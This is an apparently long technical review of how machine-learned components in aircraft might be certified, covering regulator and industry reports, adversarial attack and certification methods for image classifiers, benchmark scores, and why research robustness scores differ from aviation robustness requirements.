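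The team first compared several bounds on very small models and then applied them to the aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, some of the bounds gave precise limits on the gap, which adds confidence that the behaviour seen in testing will persist. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. Galibert and colleagues also warn that a model can score better on some measures based on the size of a network's weights, yet do worse on new data.

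This is awkward for manufacturers, because the tasks they find hardest to program by hand, such as recognising objects in images, usually need deep networks. Galibert and colleagues suggest supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They also tried two ways of correcting an unbalanced ACAS Xu dataset, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

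### How far the robustness methods go

The MLEAP team compared three kinds of method for assessing robustness. Statistical methods calculate metrics on test data, formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods involve running the system and judging its behaviour, often with human experts. The table gives the team's verdicts on some of the properties it considered. Stability here means that small variations in ordinary inputs have little effect. Relevance concerns which parts of an input account for the output, and reachability concerns which states the whole system can get into as the model keeps acting on it.

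| Property | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, as the algorithm is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained model | Usable, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Usable for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Usable together with statistical methods |
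| Relevance | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable together with empirical methods |
| Reachability | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Scalability | Needs human intervention | Possible through sampling | Possible, but only locally |

Galibert and colleagues label the table an a priori assessment, so it records their judgement rather than test scores. Most proofs hold only "locally", meaning that they cover only the surroundings of particular inputs. The team thinks validation can still be useful if developers define the property properly. It also reports that most of the tools are still academic, although a few industrial ones are appearing.

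Numalis has a commercial interest in this verdict. It sells Saimple, a tool that uses a formal method to measure the robustness of neural networks, and it edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards on the same subject. This does not make the assessment wrong, and the team acknowledges problems of scale, but the limits the team admits deserve more weight than its general optimism.

The National Academies committee was harsher, concluding that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the perception models of the day and that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for very large models such as language models. It looked at the leading method in an international competition for verifying neural networks and noted that researchers had benchmarked such methods on collections of small images such as MNIST and CIFAR.

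The committee also doubts that developers are proving the most useful property. Most proofs cover small changes to an image, but many applications must handle changes in the weather, which simple image alterations often cannot describe. The committee thinks researchers could use generative models to learn what such changes look like and then verify a network against them. It calls early work on this promising.

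The findings of MLEAP and the committee are compatible, because a proof about one small region can be useful evidence for an applicant even if nobody can verify a whole camera-based perception system. But their findings weaken Vidot and colleagues' hope that proof could replace a large amount of testing, at least for image-based systems.

### Requirements and traceability

Agogino and colleagues set out the minimum evidence an applicant should provide for a learned component under six headings: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. They concentrate on neural networks that developers train in advance and then freeze.

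Some of this evidence concerns requirements that engineers can write in a formal language, so that a tool can check them before anyone trains a model. In the earlier gear-warning example, one requirement might be that the alert sounds whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with the gear up, and another that it stays silent whenever the flaps are set for landing. The two are consistent, because some situations satisfy both. But they are not realisable, meaning that no software could satisfy both in every situation. If the aircraft were below 500 feet with the gear up and the flaps set for landing, the alert would have to be on and off at once. NASA's FRET tool can check for such conflicts.

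Such a check is useful for a learned component, but it covers only what engineers can express formally. Traceability remains a problem. Agogino and colleagues think that developers can readily link inputs such as airspeed, altitude and air temperature to the operational design domain, but they call the lack of such a link for images a known gap. They say that patterns of activity inside a network could potentially provide the link, if researchers find patterns that correspond to concepts in the requirements, such as the runway's centreline. A verification tool can then check a requirement in terms of those patterns.

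Agogino and colleagues consider random tests insufficient for a well-trained component, because its remaining failures are likely to be rare, and they recommend searching deliberately for extreme cases. They also warn that a model can learn to exploit errors in a simulator and then perform worse in the real world, so the test data should include as many real samples as possible.

The contributors developed many of the tools they describe and say the report draws mainly on their own research. They have applied individual techniques to real examples but have not taken any component through the whole process. Tambon and colleagues likewise found almost no detailed case studies in the academic literature.

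### Monitors as a second line of defence

After Congress asked for a research plan in 2018, the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that existing assurance practices had no requirements for learning from data. The agency later sponsored *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report on work done between September 2021 and September 2024. The report was published in June 2026, nearly two years after that work ended.

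The project evaluated current verification methods and two ways of reducing risk, run-time assurance and contingency management. In run-time assurance, a separate monitor checks the learned component and switches to a trusted backup when something goes wrong. Contingency management covers what the aircraft does after a problem. The report found that developers need better methods for managing uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI systems.

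These recommendations are compatible with the FAA's wish to keep existing regulation, because the new standards would operate under it. They also give the surrounding system a larger role than Vidot and colleagues did. Agogino and colleagues similarly rely on the architecture to stop inputs that fall outside the operational design domain from reaching the model.

In a 2020 report on certifying learned systems, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research group, listed as one of the open questions whether monitors of this type can work for every application, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they cannot. A simple monitor can reject an impossible altitude, but to reject a wrong runway position it needs another source of information about where the runway is, such as satellite navigation and a map.

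In a newer FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, use an AI-assisted runway alignment system at level A, the most stringent assurance level, as their example. They build their case from structured arguments about the system's properties, so their work may supply part of the detailed example that the earlier reviews could not find.

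### How much evidence is enough

DO-178C's coverage requirements tell applicants how much evidence to provide for conventional software at a given assurance level, but none of these reviews sets an equivalent for learned components. Agogino and colleagues leave the question to a future revision. The MLEAP team says its work on data is not prescriptive, and the project's disclaimer says its findings do not necessarily reflect EASA's views.

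MLEAP may still influence what applicants have to do. EASA used the first findings in its guidance on machine learning and expects the final ones to support its rulemaking and its work in the joint industry group drafting ED-324/ARP6983. A vendor of verification tools and a subsidiary of an aircraft manufacturer have therefore helped shape the guidance for their own industry. Authorities need this expertise, and a public testing laboratory was also involved, which provides some balance, but the arrangement gives outsiders a good reason to repeat the experiments.

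Some of the same people were involved in several of these reviews, so the reviews are not fully independent. Gabreau, an Airbus engineer, contributed to both the survey by Vidot and colleagues and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, and Vidot attended some of the workshops for the white paper. An EASA specialist reviewed the white paper, and the Numalis engineer who led the company's MLEAP work had been an invited speaker. The agreement between these documents partly reflects a small community whose members know each other's work. The National Academies report is a useful check because it comes from another country and covers other industries.

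The National Academies committee also says that manufacturers should have to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it comes into broad use, and that regulators should not wait until after accidents to investigate. Aviation already has this rule, and the FAA usually becomes involved early in development. The US road-safety regulator more often becomes involved near the end, so the proposal would change much more for cars than for aircraft.

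For aviation, Agogino and colleagues propose a more modest next step, which is to apply their recommendations from beginning to end to a real learned function in a low-criticality aircraft system. A failure there would do little harm, and the authority and the manufacturer could find out which evidence they need before anyone attempts a flight-critical function.

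## How research measures robustness

Research on adversarial robustness starts from the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, traces the subject to computer security. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could mislead a trained classifier by solving for a suitable change to its input. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, which could get an altered picture wrong even when it looked identical to the original. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

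Researchers still use the terms "attack" and "defence", although the mathematics does not require an attacker. An attack is a search for the worst case among small changes.

### Distance and budget

To say what counts as small, researchers treat an image as a long list of numbers, usually brightness levels from 0 to 255 divided by 255. They then measure the change between two images with one of the ℓp norms:

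- ℓ0 is the number of values that differ;
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance that a test or proof considers. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, every value in the image may rise or fall by up to 8 brightness levels. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if

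for all *x′* with ‖*x* − *x′*‖ₚ ≤ ε, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

Robustness here is a local property: it describes how a network behaves around a given input, and its definition does not refer to the correct label. A network that confidently mistakes a taxiway for a runway can therefore be robust at that image. Brau and colleagues stress that a proof of robustness shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

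### How an attack searches for a violation

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss *L*, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label *y*. Most attacks use the same methods, but keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues developed, does this in one step:

*x*_adv = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

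The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each value in the image, how quickly the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, raising a value by the full budget where the gradient is positive and lowering it by the same amount where it is negative. The attacker then runs the altered image through the model to see whether the answer has changed.

A made-up classifier shows why such tiny changes can matter. Its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 shifts each value by about 0.031 in whichever direction lowers the score, so the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or roughly 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.017. This fits the observation by Brau and colleagues that adversarial changes take little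 computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

For this linear classifier, one step finds the worst case exactly. The loss of a neural network curves, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack on neural networks, therefore takes many small steps:

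1. Start from a random point within the budget around *x*.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Under ℓ∞, this means that any value more than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted value, and all values stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then check the model's answer.

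Each update is *x*ᵢ₊₁ = Π(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*))), where Π is the projection. Vidot and colleagues print the update without Π, but the attack needs it to stay within the budget. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, so without the projection, ten steps could change a value by 20/255.

The number and size of PGD steps differ between papers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD for 20 and for 100 steps, with each step a tenth of the budget. A reported accuracy under PGD is therefore incomplete without these settings. Other attacks, such as DeepFool under ℓ2, search for the smallest change that alters the answer.

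All these attacks use the gradient, which requires full access to the model. Developers have this access when they test their own network. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection against outsiders. Vidot and colleagues report that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, and that Li and colleagues fooled ImageNet models without querying them.

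### Training against the attack

The most common defence is adversarial training. Madry and colleagues expressed it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of *L*_θ(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change to the image, and E for the average over the data. The inner part is a search for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the training program runs an attack such as ten-step PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights using the altered images.

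Adversarial training can make a model much harder to fool, but it does not guarantee robustness, because the inner search with PGD may miss the most damaging change. Training then reduces a loss that is lower than the true worst case.

Adversarial training is also slow, since ten attack steps mean ten additional gradient calculations per batch. One-step attacks are faster but can leave the model with no robustness to larger perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a one-step method with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Accuracy under attack was similar at a perturbation budget of 8/255, at 22.68% for the one-step method and 23.78% for PGD, but fell to 0% and 4.13% at 32/255. Even with ten-step PGD, robustness on test images often peaks partway through training and then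 declines, while robustness on the training images continues to improve.

How well a defence works also depends on the norm used in training. For example, a network might be trained on CIFAR images against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which allow each value to change by up to 8 brightness levels. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can change a single value by about 127 levels, far more than the training allowed. But changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the attacker's limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness to one does not establish robustness to the other. Vidot and colleagues report that defences tuned to one norm often do worse against attacks that use another. In a small sample of ten CIFAR-10 models, *Auto-ART* (2026) puts the average worst-case gap across norms at 23.5 percentage points.

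### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Robustness papers report up to three scores for the same model and test set.

| Score | An image counts if the model classifies it correctly and... | Relation to true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | nothing further is required | Upper bound, usually loose |
| Accuracy under a named attack | that attack finds no change within the budget that alters the answer | Upper bound |
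| Certified accuracy | a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the answer | Lower bound |

True robust accuracy is the share of images on which the model is both correct and robust. Researchers can rarely compute it for a large network, but they can set upper and lower bounds on it. Suppose a model classifies 930 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack changes the answer on 200 of those, and a proof of robustness succeeds for 550 of the remaining 730. True robust accuracy on this test set then lies between 55% and 73%. For the other 180 images, a better attack might change the answer, or a better proof method might establish robustness.

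"Certified" here refers only to the proof. No authority or other third party has given assurance about the model.

An attack can prove that a model is not robust at an image, because one counterexample is enough. A failed attack proves very little, because it checks so few of the possible changes. The ℓ∞ region around a CIFAR image has 2³⁰⁷² corners alone, where every value is pushed fully up or fully down, and PGD tests a few dozen points. Some defences only make the gradient useless, so gradient-based attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it resists known attacks, and a stronger or better-tuned attack later weakens it. Vidot and colleagues therefore repeat the advice to test each defence with an attack designed specifically against it.

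The choice of attack affects the robustness score. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a network design on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data, and it scored 73.52% under 40-step PGD. The same design scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, even though it was trained for twice as long, which improved robustness in their experiments.

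AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. It is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and researchers widely regard it as the most reliable benchmark. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* found that BETA, an attack constructed differently, gave results that matched AutoAttack's. This agreement makes it less likely that the leaderboard scores are far too high, but both methods search for adversarial inputs and can miss some, so the scores remain upper bounds on true robustness.

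A lower bound on robustness requires a proof. Solvers and abstract interpretation can provide one for an existing network. Lipschitz margins and randomized smoothing give a certified radius, a distance within which the answer provably cannot change.

### A certified radius from the output margin

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring class. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A large margin suggests a robust answer only if small changes to the input cannot change the scores much.

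The Lipschitz constant limits how quickly they can change. If a network *F* has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of *L* (a different *L* from the loss), then moving the input by a distance *r* moves its list of scores by at most *L* × *r*. For a margin *M*, the certified radius is

*M* / (√2 × *L*).

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, the radius is 2/(√2 × 4) ≈ 0.35. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie lowers the winning score by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1. This moves the list of scores by √(1² + 1²) = √2, which is where the √2 in the formula comes from. The scores move at most four times as far as the input, so the input must move at least √2/4 ≈ 0.35 to produce a tie, and any smaller change leaves the answer the same.

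The calculation takes a single run of the network if *L* is known. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe value for *L*, but usually a very pessimistic one. If each of ten layers could double a change, the product would be 1,024, and the certified radius for a margin of 2 would be only about 0.001.

Researchers therefore design networks in which no layer can enlarge a change, so that the product is at most 1. They can penalise weights that break this rule, construct the weights so that they always satisfy it, or restrict each training update to permitted weights. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the final weights satisfy the rule, because training may stop slightly outside the limit. The training objective must also reward large margins, or the certificates will be valid but too small to be useful.

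Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network starts with a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The bounded network's margin declines slowly, and its certified radius is about 0.24. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness when the Lipschitz constant is unknown.

Robustness is also separate from the ability to prove it. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool yet offer no means of proof, while a linear classifier's radius can be calculated exactly but may be tiny. Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Wu and colleagues' vision transformers, which do very well under attack, therefore cannot use this method without changes to their design. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer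 certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A certified score is a true lower bound only when the certifying software is correct. A common algorithm for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite an especially bad case, in which Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in a published certifier. The certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, yet attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share of the images.

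### A certified radius from a noisy vote

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most frequent answer.

A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so the vote shares cannot change abruptly. If *p*_A is the probability of the leading class under noise and *p*_B that of the runner-up, the certified ℓ2 radius is

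(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Smoothing is thus closely related to the Lipschitz method. The noise limits how fast the transformed vote shares can change, whatever the original network does.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed model, so a developer who certified that model but installed the original classifier would have no guarantee for what was installed.

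A smoothing certificate is also probabilistic, because nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network. The developer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower limit that holds with a chosen confidence. Even if all of 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9993, which caps the radius at roughly 1.6 for σ = 0.5. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), false certificates typically remain below 0.1%, and each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. Most researchers have therefore tested smoothing on 1,000 images or fewer. Hu and colleagues, who develop the competing Lipschitz approach, consider even 0.1% too high for security-critical use. More samples reduce the risk of a false certificate but require more computation.

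### Current scores

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The table combines the best CIFAR-10 result he reports under ℓ∞ with Wu and colleagues' results and Hu and colleagues' certified scores.

| Benchmark | Norm and budget | Kind of score | Clean accuracy | Robust or certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
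| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | Certified | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
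| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | 63.6% | 55.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certified | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The leading ℓ∞ models still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and further gains seem to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues describe a model that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers extrapolated that reaching their predicted ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

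Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis misclassifies 6.4% of them, against 0.5% for the best conventional model. Part of that difference arises because the two models have different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust model with a conventional one of the same or a similar design, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, under the same norm and budget.

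The certified scores in the table come from Lipschitz-bounded networks. Hu and colleagues compare them only with other Lipschitz-bounded networks, so a smoothed model might score higher at some budgets. Training used low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that the certificates then depend on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

Under ℓ2, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 55.8% at a distance of 108/255 (about 0.42), while Wu and colleagues' model scores 86.06% under attack at the larger distance of 0.5. The figures come from different models, so they are not lower and upper bounds on one model's robustness, but they give a rough idea of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The certified ℓ2 scores are an even weaker guide to performance on the ℓ∞ benchmark, because on a CIFAR image an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of just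 under 2/255, about a quarter of the usual budget.

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two budgets. The network for the larger budget lost 16 points of clean accuracy and still had a certified score of only 22.4%. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is also a small change to a whole image. It allows one value to go from black to white, but spread evenly over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it changes each value by about 0.6 of a brightness level.

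## Why a robustness score is not yet compliance evidence

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its runway detector gives the right answer on 75% of test images under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, about what the best CIFAR-10 models achieve. An assessor would still have to work out which requirement this figure helps to meet, even if it were 99%. Aviation documents also require robustness, but in them the word mostly means something else.

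### Definitions of robustness and stability

Vidot and colleagues report that DO-178C defines robustness as the extent to which software can continue to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. This is operational robustness, which testers of the gear warning check by entering impossible heights. Adversarial robustness requires only that the answer stay the same for all inputs within a distance ε of a given input.

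EASA has changed how it uses the word "robustness". Vidot and colleagues cite an early roadmap in which a learned system is robust if it produces the same outputs when an input varies within a region. This is close to the research definition. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) calls this kind of property "stability" and uses "robustness" for something much broader. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 also defines stability.

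| Source | Term | What must hold | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Robustness | The software continues to operate correctly | Abnormal inputs and conditions |
| EASA, 2024 | Robustness | The system maintains its level of performance | All foreseeable conditions |
| EASA, 2024 | Stability of the model | The output changes by less than a set amount | Inputs within a small distance of each other |
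| ISO/IEC draft | Stability | The output does not vary | Specified perturbations |
| Adversarial robustness research | Robustness | The predicted class stays the same | Every input within ε of a given input |

A research robustness score is therefore closest to what EASA now calls stability. EASA writes the property as

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε.

In EASA's formula, δ is the limit on the input and ε is the tolerance on the output. The research literature uses these symbols differently, so they are easy to confuse. EASA's formula suits a runway detector better than the research definition does, because the detector returns coordinates and a slight shift in them may be acceptable.

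EASA divides the robustness of a learned component into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data), adversarial cases, and singular points, where the mathematics is not well behaved. An attack score covers only the adversarial cases. EASA may change this wording again, since it has released a proposed third issue of the paper for comment.

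Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, adds that DO-178C treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as an inadequacy in the requirements. If a landing-gear warning misbehaves at a height of −3,000 feet, the team writes a requirement for that case and codes it. Developers can't add a line of code like this to a learned model. Pai argues that a model's robustness failures occur because developers have not adequately defined the operational design domain (ODD) or how often different inputs occur within it, and that they should include aberrant and extreme inputs in both definitions.

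### Small distances and ordinary weather

Vidot and colleagues distinguish natural perturbations, such as sensor noise, from those caused by failures, such as invalid data from a degraded sensor, and from malicious ones. A norm ball, the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget, is defined by the size of a change regardless of its cause. It therefore includes every change within the budget, many of which no camera would produce, and leaves out larger changes even when they are common.

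The table gives the size of four changes to a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| An attack moves each value up or down by 8 levels | 0.03 | 13.9 |
| The whole image becomes 26 levels brighter | 0.10 | 45.2 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels | about 0.04 | 3.5 |
| One row of pixels fails and drops from mid-grey to black | 0.50 | 13.9 |

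The brightening is more than three times the common budget of 8/255, yet it may be harmless. The contrast between the runway and the grass stays the same as long as no value reaches the maximum. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, uniform brightening leaves the score unchanged if half the weights are positive, while an attack of size 8/255 lowers it by 0.96.

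Even the faint noise usually falls outside the ℓ∞ ball, because about a dozen of the 196,608 values change by more than 8 levels. Under ℓ2, the failed row is exactly as far from the original image as the attack is, although the two have almost nothing else in common. Distance is a poor guide to whether a change is likely or dangerous. A detector's score at 8/255, whether excellent or terrible, therefore does not establish how well it will cope with changes in sunlight during its service life.

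### Test images and the whole domain

An attack or a proof applies only to inputs close to particular images, but EASA wants applicants to verify a model's stability throughout the operational design domain, in nominal cases as well as at singular points, edges and corners. Test cases should include adverse conditions such as snow and fog. An EASA paper for a September 2026 conference similarly describes assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, and lists robustness testing as part of that evidence.

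The certified region around a test image is very small by comparison. Suppose a white runway marking has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt beside it 80. If the edge of the marking moves by a tenth of a pixel between two video frames, a pixel on the edge can change by 12 levels, which is more than the 8 levels an 8/255 ball allows. The certificate for the first frame then does not cover the next frame of the same runway, let alone images of another airport.

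More test images help, but they do not guarantee coverage of the ODD. EASA asks for performance figures that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Take six parameters, such as distance, visibility and time of day, each divided into four bands. There are 4,096 combinations across all six parameters but only 240 pairs of bands from different parameters, and a few dozen well-chosen images could include every pair at least once. A developer could meet this coverage target and still know little about most combinations. For stability, EASA asks for coverage of the whole ODD but gives no measure for deciding when an applicant has achieved it.

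The ODD may also lack a parameter that matters. EASA uses "novelty" for data that fit the ODD as written but would fall outside a complete description of it. New runway lights of an unfamiliar colour might be an example. Robustness around the old images offers no protection against this, because nobody thought to include the new lights. According to Tambon and colleagues, the DEEL programme counts a system's efficiency outside its usual operating conditions as part of robustness, so a score based on the old images leaves out even more of what robustness covers.

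### Changed answers and hazardous effects

A robustness benchmark counts a failure whenever the predicted class changes. Whether that failure affects an aircraft depends on how the rest of the system uses the prediction.

Pai's example is a system that warns a taxiing crew about "No Entry" signs. A neural network processes camera images, and a simple rule confirms a sign when the network detects one in at least six of 12 successive images. The crew would therefore still get the warning if the network missed the sign in up to six of those images, but not if it missed seven. A benchmark counts each miss as an equal failure because it has no rule after the network.

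The opposite error is more dangerous. If snow partly covers a sign, the network might miss it in all 12 images. Each answer could be stable within the budget, and the crew would still get no warning. Robust accuracy would count these images as errors, but only if the test set contained snow-covered signs.

For a runway detector, the size of the error matters too. If a camera with a 40-degree field of view produces images 256 pixels wide, one pixel corresponds to about 5.5 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres and about half a metre at 200 metres. An error of a few pixels may therefore be serious far from the runway and trivial near it, or the reverse if the aircraft has less time to correct the error near the runway. The output tolerance in EASA's formula can reflect this judgement, but system engineers have to set its value, and a single value will probably not suit the whole approach.

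### Shares of images and rates of failure

Safety targets limit how often something may go wrong, per flight hour or per use. In Pai's example, the network and its confirmation rule may fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The rule tolerates several misses, so Pai derives a looser limit for the network alone, which may miss a sign in at most 10% of images.

That 10% isn't comparable with robust accuracy, even though both are shares of images. Pai's figure is an average over images as they occur in service. Robust accuracy depends on whether any damaging change exists within the budget, regardless of how often that change occurs.

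Suppose a detector gets 1,000 test images right, but an attack finds a damaging change for 250 of them. The benchmark score is 75%. Such changes add almost nothing to the failure rate if they almost never arise by chance, but they could cause failures on a quarter of images if an attacker can apply them at will. To turn the score into a failure rate, the developer would need the probability of each kind of change, which the benchmark does not contain.

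Pai suggests connecting the two by splitting the total allowed error into a part for robustness failures and a part for ordinary errors on unseen data. The developer might express the first part through the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failure, but Pai leaves the details to future work. His derivation also treats the 12 images as independent, which he acknowledges is false for successive video frames, so developers would have to check the finished component on realistic sequences. He notes that his requirements are too optimistic because they cover only missed signs, not false alarms.

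### Who could justify a value of ε

In research, the perturbation budget is largely a convention. Vidot and colleagues describe the usual criterion as noise that people cannot perceive or that stays below a threshold. Human perception is a sensible standard for studying why networks fail where people do not, but it is unrelated to the conditions that affect a camera on an aircraft. EASA names sensor noise, snow and fog in its objectives but does not set their magnitudes, so the applicant has to propose and defend them.

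This information would have to come from several sources. The camera's manufacturer can specify its noise and likely faults, and engineers can measure how much dirt collects on the lens and how much the mounting vibrates. The operational design domain (ODD) sets the minimum visibility. For deliberate interference, a security assessment would have to determine what an attacker can reach.

Even when ε is well founded, a norm ball can be a poor model of the specified disturbance. If the specification gives random noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels, an ℓ∞ budget of 12 levels would contain all the noise in about 99.96% of images, so 12 would be a reasonable ε to derive from a data sheet. But the same ball also contains every adversarial pattern of up to 12 levels, and random noise practically never produces these. A detector could therefore fail the test because of patterns that the specification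 gives no reason to expect. An applicant may accept this as a deliberately conservative test, though current networks would probably do very badly at it. Otherwise it makes more sense to sample the specified noise many times and report how often the detector goes wrong.

For fog, the ODD can supply the perturbation directly. Under one common definition, visibility *V* is the distance at which only 5% of an object's original contrast remains. In uniform fog, a point at distance *d* keeps the fraction

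*t* = 0.05^(*d*/*V*)

of its own brightness, and the brightness of the fog replaces the rest. With visibility of 2 kilometres and a runway 1 kilometre away, *t* is about 0.22. If the fog has a brightness of 180, the white marking goes from 200 to about 185 and the asphalt from 80 to about 158. Their difference shrinks from 120 levels to 27. The asphalt has changed by 78 levels, nearly ten times the common budget, in conditions that the ODD explicitly allows.

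This calculation ignores the camera's exposure adjustments and the patchiness of real fog. Its advantage is that an engineer can question each assumption, which isn't possible with 8/255 because that number does not refer to anything outside the image.

### Benchmarks with noise, blur and weather

Researchers have also built tests that resemble service conditions more closely. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions included several kinds of noise and blur, as well as snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness and contrast.

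A model's score on one corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The final score is the average of the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, a standard image network that misclassifies 23.9% of the clean photographs, scored 76.7%, which means it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted images.

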